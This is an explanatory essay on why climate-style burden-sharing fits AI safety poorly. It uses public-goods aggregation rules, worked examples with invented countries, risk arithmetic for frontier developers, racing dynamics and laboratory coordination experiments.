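# Why climate-style burden-sharing misfits AI safety, and where it still applies

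## How climate cuts are shared out, and why people propose the same for AI

Burden-sharing means dividing the cost or effort of a common goal among countries, by an agreed rule or by negotiation. Climate policy is the best-known case. Governments have argued since the early 1990s over how much each of them should cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and they have tried two ways of deciding. More recently, politicians and scholars have suggested treating the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly, as a duty that all countries share, with some owing more than others.

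### Public goods and free riders

Ten households on a dark lane would all like a street lamp. Once it is up, nobody can stop a neighbour who refused to chip in from using its light, and his use of it leaves no less for the others. Economists call anything with these two properties a public good. The neighbour is free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Every household can reason as he does, and if enough of them do, the lane stays dark, even though each would rather have paid a tenth of the cost than have no lamp.

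A global public good has the same two properties on a world scale. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues list a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A country that keeps burning coal still benefits from its neighbours' wind farms. The households on the lane could ask the local council to fund the lamp from everybody's taxes, but countries have no government above them, so they have to agree among themselves on who does what.

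### A limit first, then a division

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that warming rises in nearly a straight line with the total amount people have emitted. A tonne has the same effect on temperature whether it came from Texas or Gujarat. Researchers can therefore set the global total separately from each country's share. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (Nicole van den Berg, 2019) describes the usual procedure: fix a global amount of emissions that fits a chosen temperature limit, then apply a rule that allots the emissions, or the cuts, to countries.

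There are many rules for sharing out climate cuts. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* draws on more than 40 studies of what a fair contribution would be. Most of these rules build on three ideas. Under past responsibility, a country's effort depends on how much it has already emitted, because whoever did most to cause the problem should do most to fix it. Under ability to pay, it depends on the country's wealth. Under equal emissions per person, everybody has the same claim on the atmosphere, so a country may emit in proportion to its population and has to cut anything above that.

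The differences are easier to see in an invented world of three countries. Arden is rich and industrialised early. Brell is middle-income and industrialised later, and Corva is poor and populous. Together they emit 100 million tonnes a year. To stay within their temperature limit, they must reduce that to 60 million, so they have 40 million tonnes of cuts to share out.

| | Arden | Brell | Corva | Total |
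|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (millions) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Income (billion dollars a year) | 500 | 350 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Emissions today (million tonnes a year) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Emissions since 1850 (million tonnes) | 3,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

Shares based on past responsibility can be calculated with the formula that *The global mismatch between equitable carbon dioxide removal liability and capacity* uses to divide up the carbon dioxide countries must remove from the air. The formula divides a country's emissions since 1850 by the total for all countries over the same period, then multiplies the result by the amount to be shared. Arden has emitted 3,500 of the 5,000 million tonnes, or 70 per cent, so its share of the 40 is 28.

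Ability to pay, in its simplest form, uses shares of income instead. Arden earns half the world's income and so makes half the cuts, 20 million tonnes. (Researchers usually work with income per person and more elaborate formulas, but the idea is the same.)

If emissions are shared equally per person, each of the 100 million people gets 0.6 tonnes of the permitted 60 million. Arden's 10 million people may then emit 6 million tonnes. They now emit 40 million, so they have to cut 34 million. Corva's people may emit 36 million tonnes and now emit only 20 million, so they can emit 16 million more.

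| Cut required (million tonnes a year) | Arden | Brell | Corva | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past responsibility | 28 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Ability to pay | 20 | 14 | 6 | 40 |
| Equal emissions per person | 34 | 22 | −16 | 40 |

Brell's cut nearly triples between the top row and the bottom one, so its diplomats would presumably favour a rule that gives it a smaller cut. Every row still adds up to 40, because the choice of rule changes only how the cuts are divided. Arden can also make some of its cuts outside its borders. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country can meet its share partly by paying for cuts abroad. This works because avoiding a tonne of emissions in Corva helps the climate exactly as much as avoiding a tonne in Arden.

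### Why the rules stay in dispute

Each rule contains choices that can change the result a good deal. A standard objection to past responsibility, which *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) mentions, is that early emitters did not know what their emissions would do. In *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions*, Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025) address this by running their calculation from both 1850 and 1990, the year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published its first report. Suppose that since 1990 Arden has emitted 1,250 million tonnes, Brell 800 million and Corva 450 million. If ignorance excuses everything emitted before 1990, only these emissions count, so Arden's cut falls from 28 million tonnes to 20 million and Corva's rises from 4 million to 7.2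 million.

Allowances based on ability to pay also depend on how one measures ability. Li and colleagues tried income per person, then the interest rate a government pays on its bonds, which indicates how easily it can raise money to invest. Switching to the bond measure gave China, India and Indonesia smaller allowances and Russia, Iran and Brazil larger ones. Robiou du Pont and colleagues note that the European Union has applied the principle in practice, using income per person to divide its first target under the Paris Agreement among its member states.

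Another rule, "grandfathering", favours whoever emits most today. Every country keeps its present share of emissions, so Arden, Brell and Corva would each cut by 40 per cent. Arden would cut 16 million tonnes, its smallest cut under any rule here. Li and colleagues leave grandfathering out because they do not consider it a basis for a fair division. Robiou du Pont and colleagues argue that it still influences most studies, because they start a country's "fair" path at its current emissions. Each time researchers update the path, a country that has put off its cuts gets a higher starting point and is compared with a more lenient path.

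Some answers are more certain than others, despite the disputes. Li and colleagues applied their various rules to real countries and found that by 2021 between 84 and 90 of them, including all the major developed ones, had already used up their fair share of the emissions compatible with 1.5 °C of warming. A rich country would struggle to find one of these rules under which it has done enough. But the same researchers think it is arguably impossible for governments to agree on any single rule, and governments have not agreed on one.

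### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments did agree on a principle in 1992, when they concluded the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of later UN climate agreements. It says that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that all of them share the duty to protect the climate but they owe different amounts. The phrase leaves room for both past emissions and wealth, so governments could accept it without settling how much weight each should get.

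The convention turned the principle into lists of countries, as the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky explains in *Paris Agreement* (2021), a note for the UN's library of international law. Countries on one list, roughly the developed world, took on a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. A shorter list of richer countries also had to provide money and technology to developing ones. The remaining countries had only general duties, such as adopting climate policies and reporting on them.

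In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments negotiated binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community. The targets came to an average cut of five per cent from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. A fact sheet from UN CC:Learn, a UN training platform on climate change, describes the targets as "assigned amounts", the quantity of emissions each country was allowed. Countries could trade these amounts with one another. Developing countries accepted no new commitments.

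Kyoto is the closest governments have come to the table above, though they bargained over targets instead of using a formula. The bargaining proved hard. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* observes that strict common targets probably put off some large emitters, including the United States. When talks began on what should follow the first round of targets, few countries were willing to accept a second.

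### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated shares with targets that each country sets for itself. The method is a cycle, which UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the treaty text, lays down in four steps:

1. Each party decides on its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits it for a public registry. It must submit a new one every five years.
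2. Each party reports regularly on its emissions and on its progress towards the target. Technical experts review the report, and other governments take part in a further review.
3. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a "global stocktake", in which they assess how far their efforts taken together have brought them towards the common goals.
4. With the stocktake in hand, each party sets its next target, which should go beyond the last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition".

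A party must submit a target and take measures aimed at meeting it, but it has no legal duty to succeed. The compliance committee may not punish anyone. Bodansky explains that the designers relied instead on openness, so that other governments can see when a country sets a weak target or misses a good one. Differentiated responsibilities remain in a looser form. There are no longer lists of who must cut and who need not, and each country in effect differentiates itself by the target it picks. The negotiators kept the old division between developed and other countries only for finance, which developed countries must provide and others are merely encouraged to.

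Paris dropped only the negotiated division of the burden and kept the shared total. That total remains in the goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C, and in the stocktake, which compares the sum of the pledges with that goal. The first round of pledges fell short, as the parties admitted at the time. Even the agreement's start depended on a sum, since it took effect only after at least 55 parties with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had ratified it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice went further. It found, in an advisory opinion that does not bind states, that countries must set targets which together can hold warming to 1.5 °C, according to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025). Such a requirement is possible only because the targets can be added together.

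### The same idea applied to AI

AI safety here means the measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems, close to the definition Blomquist and colleagues use. A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Blomquist and colleagues give the fullest case for the climate comparison. They argue that a company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing, so it is likely to spend too little. A government may hold back for the same reason, and it may also fear that a rival will spend its money on more capable AI instead. Since harm from AI can cross borders, no country can buy safety for itself alone.

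The other half of their case concerns fairness. A few countries build the most advanced systems, but everyone is exposed to the risks. Poorer countries worry that safety rules will slow their own use of AI, much as they once worried that emissions limits would stop them from industrialising. That older worry led to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, so it is natural to apply the principle to AI. UN officials have also drawn the parallel, in a passage quoted by Harvard International Review which says that climate costs "do not fall evenly" and that poorer countries need help with them.

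Diplomats now use similar language. On 9 November 2026, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose supporters affirm a "common responsibility" for building safe AI and hold that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Neither proposes a plan for dividing anything up. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, comes closer in *What AI Governance Demands* (2026). She calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" with voluntary commitments that countries update regularly, though she would add checks borrowed from nuclear arms control.

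Some people who invoke climate policy have aims other than sharing out the work of AI safety. According to Harvard International Review, most experts who make the comparison would copy the IPCC, a scientific panel, rather than a treaty. In *Common but Different Futures*, Trisha Ray (2022) wants to revive the principle of differentiated responsibilities for AI's carbon footprint. The principle fits there without adjustment because the footprint is measured in tonnes.

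Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility could weaken the accountability of the leading developers and the states that host them, who have by far the most power to make AI safe. They add that an international agreement about a safety measure may be a waste of time where a single organisation can carry out the measure by itself.

Arden, Brell and Corva could argue about fair shares because they had 40 million tonnes to divide, and one country could make up for what another left undone. Suppose the three now want to share out AI safety, and the only frontier developer is in Arden. Brell trains inspectors and Corva pays for research. If Arden's developer then releases a dangerous model, it is far from clear that Brell's and Corva's efforts would offset any of the harm, or what unit could measure the offset. This raises the question of whether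 AI safety has a total that countries can divide.

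## Why dividing a burden requires contributions that add up

Whether AI safety has a total to divide depends on how different countries' efforts combine. Economists call this rule of combination the aggregation technology. *Global Public Goods*, a survey by Buchholz and Sandler (2021), lists it among four properties that influence how well the world supplies a good. The other three are non-rivalry and non-excludability, which make a good public, and how far its benefits spread.

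*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described common cases in which contributions do not simply add up, contrary to what theorists had long assumed. In one of his examples, retold in *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001), the people of a round island each build the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a family that builds twice as high as its neighbour is flooded just as badly. A search for a cure works the opposite way, because many laboratories may try and everybody benefits from whichever attempt gets furthest.

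### Five rules

The n countries contribute g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, and everyone gets an amount G of the good.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | Limiting greenhouse gases |
| Weighted sum | G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ | Reducing acid rain |
| Minimum | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Maximum | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | Diverting a comet |
| Threshold | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ if that total reaches T; otherwise G = 0 | Warning of tsunamis |

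Most of these examples come from Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023), a set of slides for the UN. The weights in the acid rain case reflect the wind, which carries one country's sulphur over its neighbours and another's out to sea. Eradication depends on the smallest contribution because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Goods that depend on the unweighted sum of contributions are called summation goods. Those that depend on the smallest contribution are weakest-link goods, those that depend on the largest are best-shot goods, and those that yield nothing until contributions reach a minimum total are threshold goods.

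Suppose Arden, Brell and Corva, the three invented countries from the climate example, contribute 12 units of effort between them. They could split the 12 evenly, have Arden contribute more than the others, or leave everything to Arden. For the weighted sum, a unit from Arden counts fully and a unit from either of the others counts half. The threshold is 10.

| Contributions of Arden, Brell and Corva | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 3, 3 | 12, 0, 0 |
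|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weighted sum | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Minimum | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Threshold | 12 | 12 | 12 |

### Why a sum can be divided freely

The three countries get the same result from every split of a given total under the sum and the threshold, since both rules depend only on the total. This makes burden-sharing possible. Governments can first fix a target T and then argue about the shares on other grounds, such as fairness or cost, because any contributions that add up to T will achieve it. Conversely, if for every target all splits give the same outcome, then the outcome depends only on the total.

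Carbon dioxide fits this closely. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of about 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. At that rate, the 40 million tonnes that Arden, Brell and Corva agreed to cut would avoid about 0.00002 °C of warming for each year they sustained the cut. The amount avoided is the same whether they share out the cuts by past emissions, wealth or population.

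The argument holds even if warming does not rise in a straight line with emissions. Damage may well grow faster than temperature, and an ice sheet may start to collapse at a particular level of warming, but neither depends on whose emissions caused the warming.

A weighted sum makes bargaining harder because the countries must also agree on the weights, but they can still negotiate over the weighted total. If a unit from Brell does half as much good as one from Arden, two units from Brell can replace one from Arden.

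A burden can't be divided this way when the result depends on the smallest contribution. If the islanders want a dike four metres high, each family has to build to four metres, so there are no shares to negotiate. When the result depends on the largest contribution, dividing 12 units into three fair shares of 4 would leave everyone with 4. One country has to supply all 12 itself, and the governments would have to settle which one.

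Governments can still share the cost in these cases, even though one country's work cannot replace another's. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, since every country had to be rid of the disease. Scott Barrett, an economist who writes on treaties, gives the figures in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The poor countries where smallpox persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home. Outside help came to about $100 million, and the World Health Assembly raised roughly a third of that by charging its members according to the World Health Organization's usual scale. A rich country could therefore owe a fair share of the money, but extra vaccination in Sweden could not have made up for an outbreak in Ethiopia.

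Many real goods lie somewhere between these rules. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, build on a 1993 paper by Richard Cornes and use one formula to connect several of them:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are weights, and ρ (rho) determines how well one country's contribution can substitute for another's. If three countries each have a weight of one third, the even split 4, 4, 4 gives 4 for any ρ. The uneven split 6, 3, 3 also gives 4 when ρ is 1, because the result is then the sum of the contributions divided by three. But it gives 3.6 when ρ is −1 and about 4.24 when ρ is 2. The result approaches the smallest contribution, 3, as ρ falls without limit, and the largest, 6, as ρ rises without limit. With equal weights, 1 is the only value of ρ at which countries can shift effort among themselves without ever changing the result.

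Arce and Sandler think these in-between cases are more common in world affairs than strict minimums and maximums. They call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. In one of their numerical examples, a unit of effort from each of two countries is worth 4 to both, while two units from one country and none from the other are worth 3. Dikes can work like this on a hilly island, because a high stretch protects the land behind it even when the sea gets in elsewhere.

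### How each rule changes the temptation to free ride

The rule for combining contributions also affects whether countries contribute at all. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to make an effort that places a burden of 3 on the country making it. If both make the effort, each gets a benefit of 4 under any rule. If only one does, each country gets a benefit of 2 under a sum, 0 under a minimum and 4 under a maximum. A country's net gain is its benefit minus any burden it bears.

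| Net gain to a country | Both act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Under the sum, a country does better by doing nothing, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other acts, and 0 instead of −1 if the other does not. Both therefore do nothing and get 0, although each would get 1 if both acted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under the minimum, the countries face a coordination game, in which each wants to act if it trusts the other to act, and to do nothing otherwise. Under the maximum, they face a game called chicken, in which only one country should act and each would prefer that the other do it.

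A threshold can produce either of the last two games. Suppose the street lamp on the dark lane costs exactly ten equal payments, one from each household. If nine households have paid, the tenth decides whether there is a lamp, so it pays. If only three have paid, a fourth payment would probably be wasted. The households may therefore end up all paying or none paying. If a cheaper lamp needs only seven payments, each household will hope to be among the three that keep their money.

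Weighted sums resemble plain sums, but Sandler expects somewhat less free riding under them because countries' contributions are no longer perfect substitutes for each other. A country whose efforts carry a large weight also has more reason to make them.

Hirshleifer concluded that people should underprovide weakest-link goods much less than goods whose contributions simply add up, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in laboratory games. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link case to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

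The theory predicts who contributes as well as how much. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who maintain a computer system together, each weighing the value of a working system against the burden of effort. If reliability depends on their total effort, the person who gains the most relative to their burden does all the work and the rest free ride. If it depends on the smallest effort, as in a weakest-link system, the person who gains the least relative to their burden determines how reliable the system is. When some people find the work harder than others, adding more people tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, but a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard.

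The aggregation rule only partly explains success or failure, though. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change are both summation goods, but governments did far better at the first. Barrett attributes much of the difference to treaty design, since the ozone agreement restricted trade with countries that stayed out and the Kyoto Protocol did not. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, finds this plausible but incomplete, because industry also had cheap substitutes for the gases that destroy ozone and nothing comparable for fossil fuels. This seems right, and it means that we can infer little about how hard a good will be to supply from the fact that it is a summation good, although we can infer that countries can share out the work.

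### Gifts between contributors

Rich countries often propose to help poorer ones contribute. With a summation good, an unconditional gift from one contributor to another may achieve nothing. Suppose Arden has 100 and gives 20 to a common fund, and Brell has 60 and gives 10. The fund holds 30, and the countries keep 80 and 50. Arden then gives Brell 5.

| | Arden before | Brell before | Arden after | Brell after |
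|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 60 | 95 | 65 |
| Paid into the fund | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Kept | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

If Arden pays in 5 less and Brell 5 more, the fund still holds 30 and each country keeps as much as it did before the gift. Both were content with that combination then, so they have no reason to change it. Economists call this the neutrality result. In the model of Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, on which Cornes and Hartley build, it holds only if the gift is small enough that Arden still contributes something afterwards and a unit costs both countries the same. Sandler adds that the total rises if the money goes from a country that pays nothing into the fund to one that does, or from a less productive contributor to a more productive one. The result also does not cover conditional payments, such as when Arden pays Corva to close a particular coal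 plant and Corva closes it.

With a weakest-link good, by contrast, a gift to the weakest contributor can raise the amount everyone gets and may leave the giver better off too, according to earlier findings reported in Caparrós and Finus's *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*. In their own model, countries that differ from one another can sustain an agreement to do more than they would have done anyway if they make well-chosen payments to each other for taking part, but not without payments. This fits the more general argument in Jayaraman and Kanbur's *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (1999) that a donor's best mix of giving money and contributing directly depends on the aggregation rule.

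Caparrós and Finus also note that help in kind essentially turns a weakest-link good back into a summation good. If a family on the island may add bricks to its neighbour's dike, its effort can replace the neighbour's. Countries could do some AI safety work for each other in the same way. For example, one country could send engineers to protect another's data centres from thieves, if the other agreed. But it could not withhold a risky model on behalf of a developer that had decided to release it.

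### The arithmetic of an AI catastrophe

Most of these examples measure effort. For the gravest dangers from AI it is easier to start from risk. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a global catastrophe in a given year, and suppose for now that the developers' risks are independent, so that an accident at one makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the year only if every developer does. The chance of that is the product of their separate chances, and the total risk P is what remains:

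P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In a made-up example, three developers have annual risks of 2, 1 and 1 per cent. The chance of a safe year is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.9605, so the total risk is about 3.95 per cent. If the riskiest developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 2.97 per cent.

Adding 190 countries that have no frontier developer and pose no risk of this kind leaves the total risk at 3.95 per cent, because each multiplies the chance of a safe year by 1. Even if all 190 passed strict safety laws, the total would stay the same unless those laws changed what the three developers did.

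The total risk can also never fall below the largest single risk. No factor in the product is greater than 1, so the chance of a safe year is at most 1 − pᵢ for the most dangerous developer. If the two developers with risks of 1 per cent closed down, the world would still face a risk of 2 per cent a year from the third.

Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and none can rely on the others to stop an attack. They put more into limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines. Countries without a frontier AI developer are in a similar position. They can prepare for harm from AI, but little of it would start within their borders, where they could prevent it.

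### Small risks nearly add up

A defender of burden-sharing can reasonably reply that percentage points of risk can be shared out like tonnes of carbon, because small risks very nearly add up. The three risks sum to 4 per cent, and the true total is 3.95. Cuts are also almost interchangeable. Halving the largest risk, from 2 per cent to 1, brings the total to 2.97 per cent, and halving both of the smaller ones, which also removes one percentage point, brings it to 2.98.

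Carbon has the same kind of floor, since the world's emissions cannot be lower than those of its largest emitter unless somebody removes carbon dioxide from the air. The floor alone therefore does not set AI apart, and a case against burden-sharing that rests only on it would apply equally to carbon.

Whether others can make up for one party's refusal depends on how much that party contributes relative to the target and how much the others can cut. If Arden refuses to cut any of its 40 million tonnes, Brell and Corva can still meet the three countries' target of 60 million by cutting their own emissions from 60 million to 20 million, though this would be painful and unfair. Suppose instead the world's governments agree to accept an AI risk of at most 1 per cent a year. The riskiest developer alone exceeds that limit, so no one else's cuts can bring the total risk within it.

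A handful of organisations contribute nearly all the risk, because only they build frontier models. A formula could in principle divide a risk target among those organisations or their home governments. Dividing it among 190 countries would mean asking most of them to reduce a contribution that is already about zero. They could help pay for a developer's safety work, as rich countries helped pay for smallpox vaccination, but the developer would still have to do the work.

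The near-sum also depends on the risks being small and separate. In the formula, if one developer cuts its risk by one percentage point, the total risk falls by one point multiplied by the chance that all the others stay safe. With risks of 1 or 2 per cent elsewhere, the total falls by about 0.97 or 0.98 of a point. If another developer had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would fall by less than half a point. Each developer's caution therefore reduces the total more when the others are careful too. In Cornes and Hartley's formula, a product is the limit as ρ approaches 0, which places it between the sum and the minimum.

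Independence is also a generous assumption, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in one company's training may also exist in another's. Suppose the two smaller developers fail only when the largest also fails. The total risk is then exactly 2 per cent. In this strict weakest-link case, halving the smaller risks would achieve nothing, while halving the largest would bring the total down to 1 per cent. The total always lies between the largest risk and the sum of all the risks, and it gets closer to the largest as the developers' failures overlap more.

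Officials can also estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but there is no agreed way to measure pᵢ, so a developer told to deliver half a percentage point could probably find an expert to support its claim that it had.

### When developers race

So far, each developer's risk has not depended on what the others do. But developers compete, and if one stops for six months to test its model, its rivals may use that time to advance their own. Suppose the riskiest of the three, which is also the leader, slows down and cuts its risk from 2 per cent to 1. The effect on overall risk depends on how the other two react.

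| Reaction of the two rivals | Leader's risk | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They slow down too | 1% | 0.5% | 1.99% |
| They carry on as before | 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| They hurry to catch up | 1% | 1.5% | 3.95% |
| They hurry even more | 1% | 2% | 4.92% |

In the third row the leader's caution has gained the world nothing, and in the fourth it has made things worse. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. When one group of countries cuts emissions, its industries face higher costs and some production moves elsewhere, raising emissions there. But the original cuts still count, and officials can subtract the extra tonnes emitted abroad. In a race, the value of the leader's contribution depends on what its rivals do, so nobody can assess it until they have acted.

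*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), ranks the outcomes for two rivals from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in any prisoner's dilemma. The essay adds humanity as a third party, which does best if both hold back and worst if both race.

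According to the essay, climate change begins as the same dilemma but becomes easier with time. The damage accumulates visibly, countries that cheat can expect others to respond, and the benefits of polluting shrink as the planet deteriorates. A race to build AGI may have none of these advantages if the first to succeed gains a permanent lead. That is a big assumption, which the essay attributes to the most pessimistic accounts of the race. The best counterargument, also from the essay, is that a racer gets the prize of 4 only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If both rivals came to believe that the winner would probably lose control, mutual restraint would be the best outcome for each of them, and the dilemma would become a coordination game. Better evidence about the dangers could therefore change the game without anyone paying countries to behave differently.

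Rivals in this position need mutual restraint, an agreement about what each of them will not do. Each party accepts limits on condition that the others accept theirs, and their contributions don't have to add up to a total. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers mutual restraint in a separate chapter from those on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage here. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argues that a threat holds an agreement together only if the countries making it would be better off carrying it out. The United States and Canada can each threaten to stop cleaning up the Great Lakes if the other stops, and under certain conditions both will believe it. The threat weakens as more countries join, because polluting more to punish one country that leaves would hurt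 all those that stay. When the United States stayed out of Kyoto, the others went ahead without it. A threat to race if the other side races looks believable on the essay's rankings, since racing together is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 1. But it won't deter anyone if the others can't detect cheating, or if they detect it too late to catch up with the winner.

### Which parts of AI safety follow which rule

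AI safety involves much more than restraint by a few developers, and its parts follow different rules. Blomquist and colleagues assign some of these parts to three types.

- **Aggregate efforts.** Their example is the joint development of standards for assessing safety. They compare this to controls on ozone-destroying gases, which needed both the countries that made the gases and those that used them.
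- **Weakest link.** Basic safety skills and monitoring belong here, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They want these in every country where anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease control needs surveillance everywhere.
- **Single best shot.** This covers breakthroughs such as better formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. They suggest concentrating resources on a few hard problems and then spreading the solutions worldwide.

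The authors present this as a way of thinking about the field, with possible examples, and do not test whether the examples behave as the theory predicts. The aggregate category fits least well. On standards, they worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules, and one such country might be enough to attract them, which sounds more like a weakest link than a sum. Barrett treats standards as a coordination problem, because each user gains when more of the others use the same one. Research on testing AI systems may be closer to a true sum if laboratories in different countries can each add to a shared body of findings.

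The weakest-link category should also be narrower. At least for catastrophic risk, it should exclude countries that neither build dangerous models nor let anyone build or run them on their territory. Such a country would join the category if a developer moved there or someone copied a stolen model onto its computers.

Best-shot work needs the fewest participants. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it whether or not anyone else helps. A state with leading developers might pay for a safety breakthrough out of self-interest, and other countries would benefit without owing a share. But they also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Research that helps people understand what goes on inside a model may also help them build more powerful and riskier ones, so a state may prefer to keep its discovery to itself. Sharing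 it may reduce some developers' risks and increase others'.

Even a safe discovery has to reach the people who need it. Polio followed one rule for discovery and another for eradication. American researchers funded by a private American charity developed the vaccines, which was enough to give the whole world the knowledge of how to make them. Eradication has been much harder because the virus must disappear from every country. A technique for controlling advanced AI might likewise need only one laboratory to discover it, but it would not reduce the risk from a developer that chose not to use it.

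## What laboratory games show about sums, weakest links and pledges

Economists have tested predictions like these by paying people to play games. In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers, receive some money and decide how much to keep and how much to spend on something that benefits the whole group. The experimenters change one rule, such as how contributions combine, and compare the results.

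### When contributions simply add up

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a simple version of the standard game. A player who does not contribute gets 5, and each contribution gives 2 to everyone in the group, including the contributor. With five players, everyone gets 10 if all contribute and 5 if nobody does. As with the two countries contributing to a sum, each player does better by not contributing, in this case getting 3 more.

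People who play such a game once often give around half of what they have, although nobody would contribute if people cared only about their own earnings. Contributions tend to fall when the game is repeated. When a good depends on the sum of contributions, a group therefore usually gets more of it than selfish players would produce, but much less than it would like.

### Weakest links and the problem of trust

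Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, but their players chose in turn. Under the weakest-link rule, the first player can safely contribute because the second sees the contribution and gains by matching it. Under the best-shot rule, the first player can give nothing and leave the second to supply the good alone or go without. Taking turns also removes the main difficulty with a weakest link, which is that people have to act before they know what the others will do.

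In the best-known treatment of *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 students chose effort levels from 1 to 7 at the same time, without talking. Each student's earnings depended on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group. Each earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

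Students had nothing to gain from free riding here, since anyone who expected everyone else to choose 7 did best by choosing 7 too. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about each other's choices. That uncertainty was enough to make the large groups fail. Within a few rounds, the lowest effort in every large group was 1, and most students had given up trying for more. But when the same two students played each other repeatedly, most pairs worked up to 7.

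Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference between pairs and large groups. Suppose a player thinks each other person is 95 per cent likely to choose 7, independently of the rest. With 14 others, the chance that they all choose 7 is only about 49 per cent. In a large group, even people who trust one another a good deal have reason to play safe.

People have less temptation to free ride on a weakest-link good, but they may still fail to supply it if they doubt that others will contribute. Unlike free riders, who need a reason to contribute, these nervous players need only to be convinced that the others will.

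### A disaster at a known threshold

Climate researchers kept the rule that players' contributions add up, but added the risk of a disaster if the total is too low. In a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, or €20 per player, they keep whatever they have left. If it does not, they may lose everything. When the chance of losing was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent only one did, and at 10 per cent none did.

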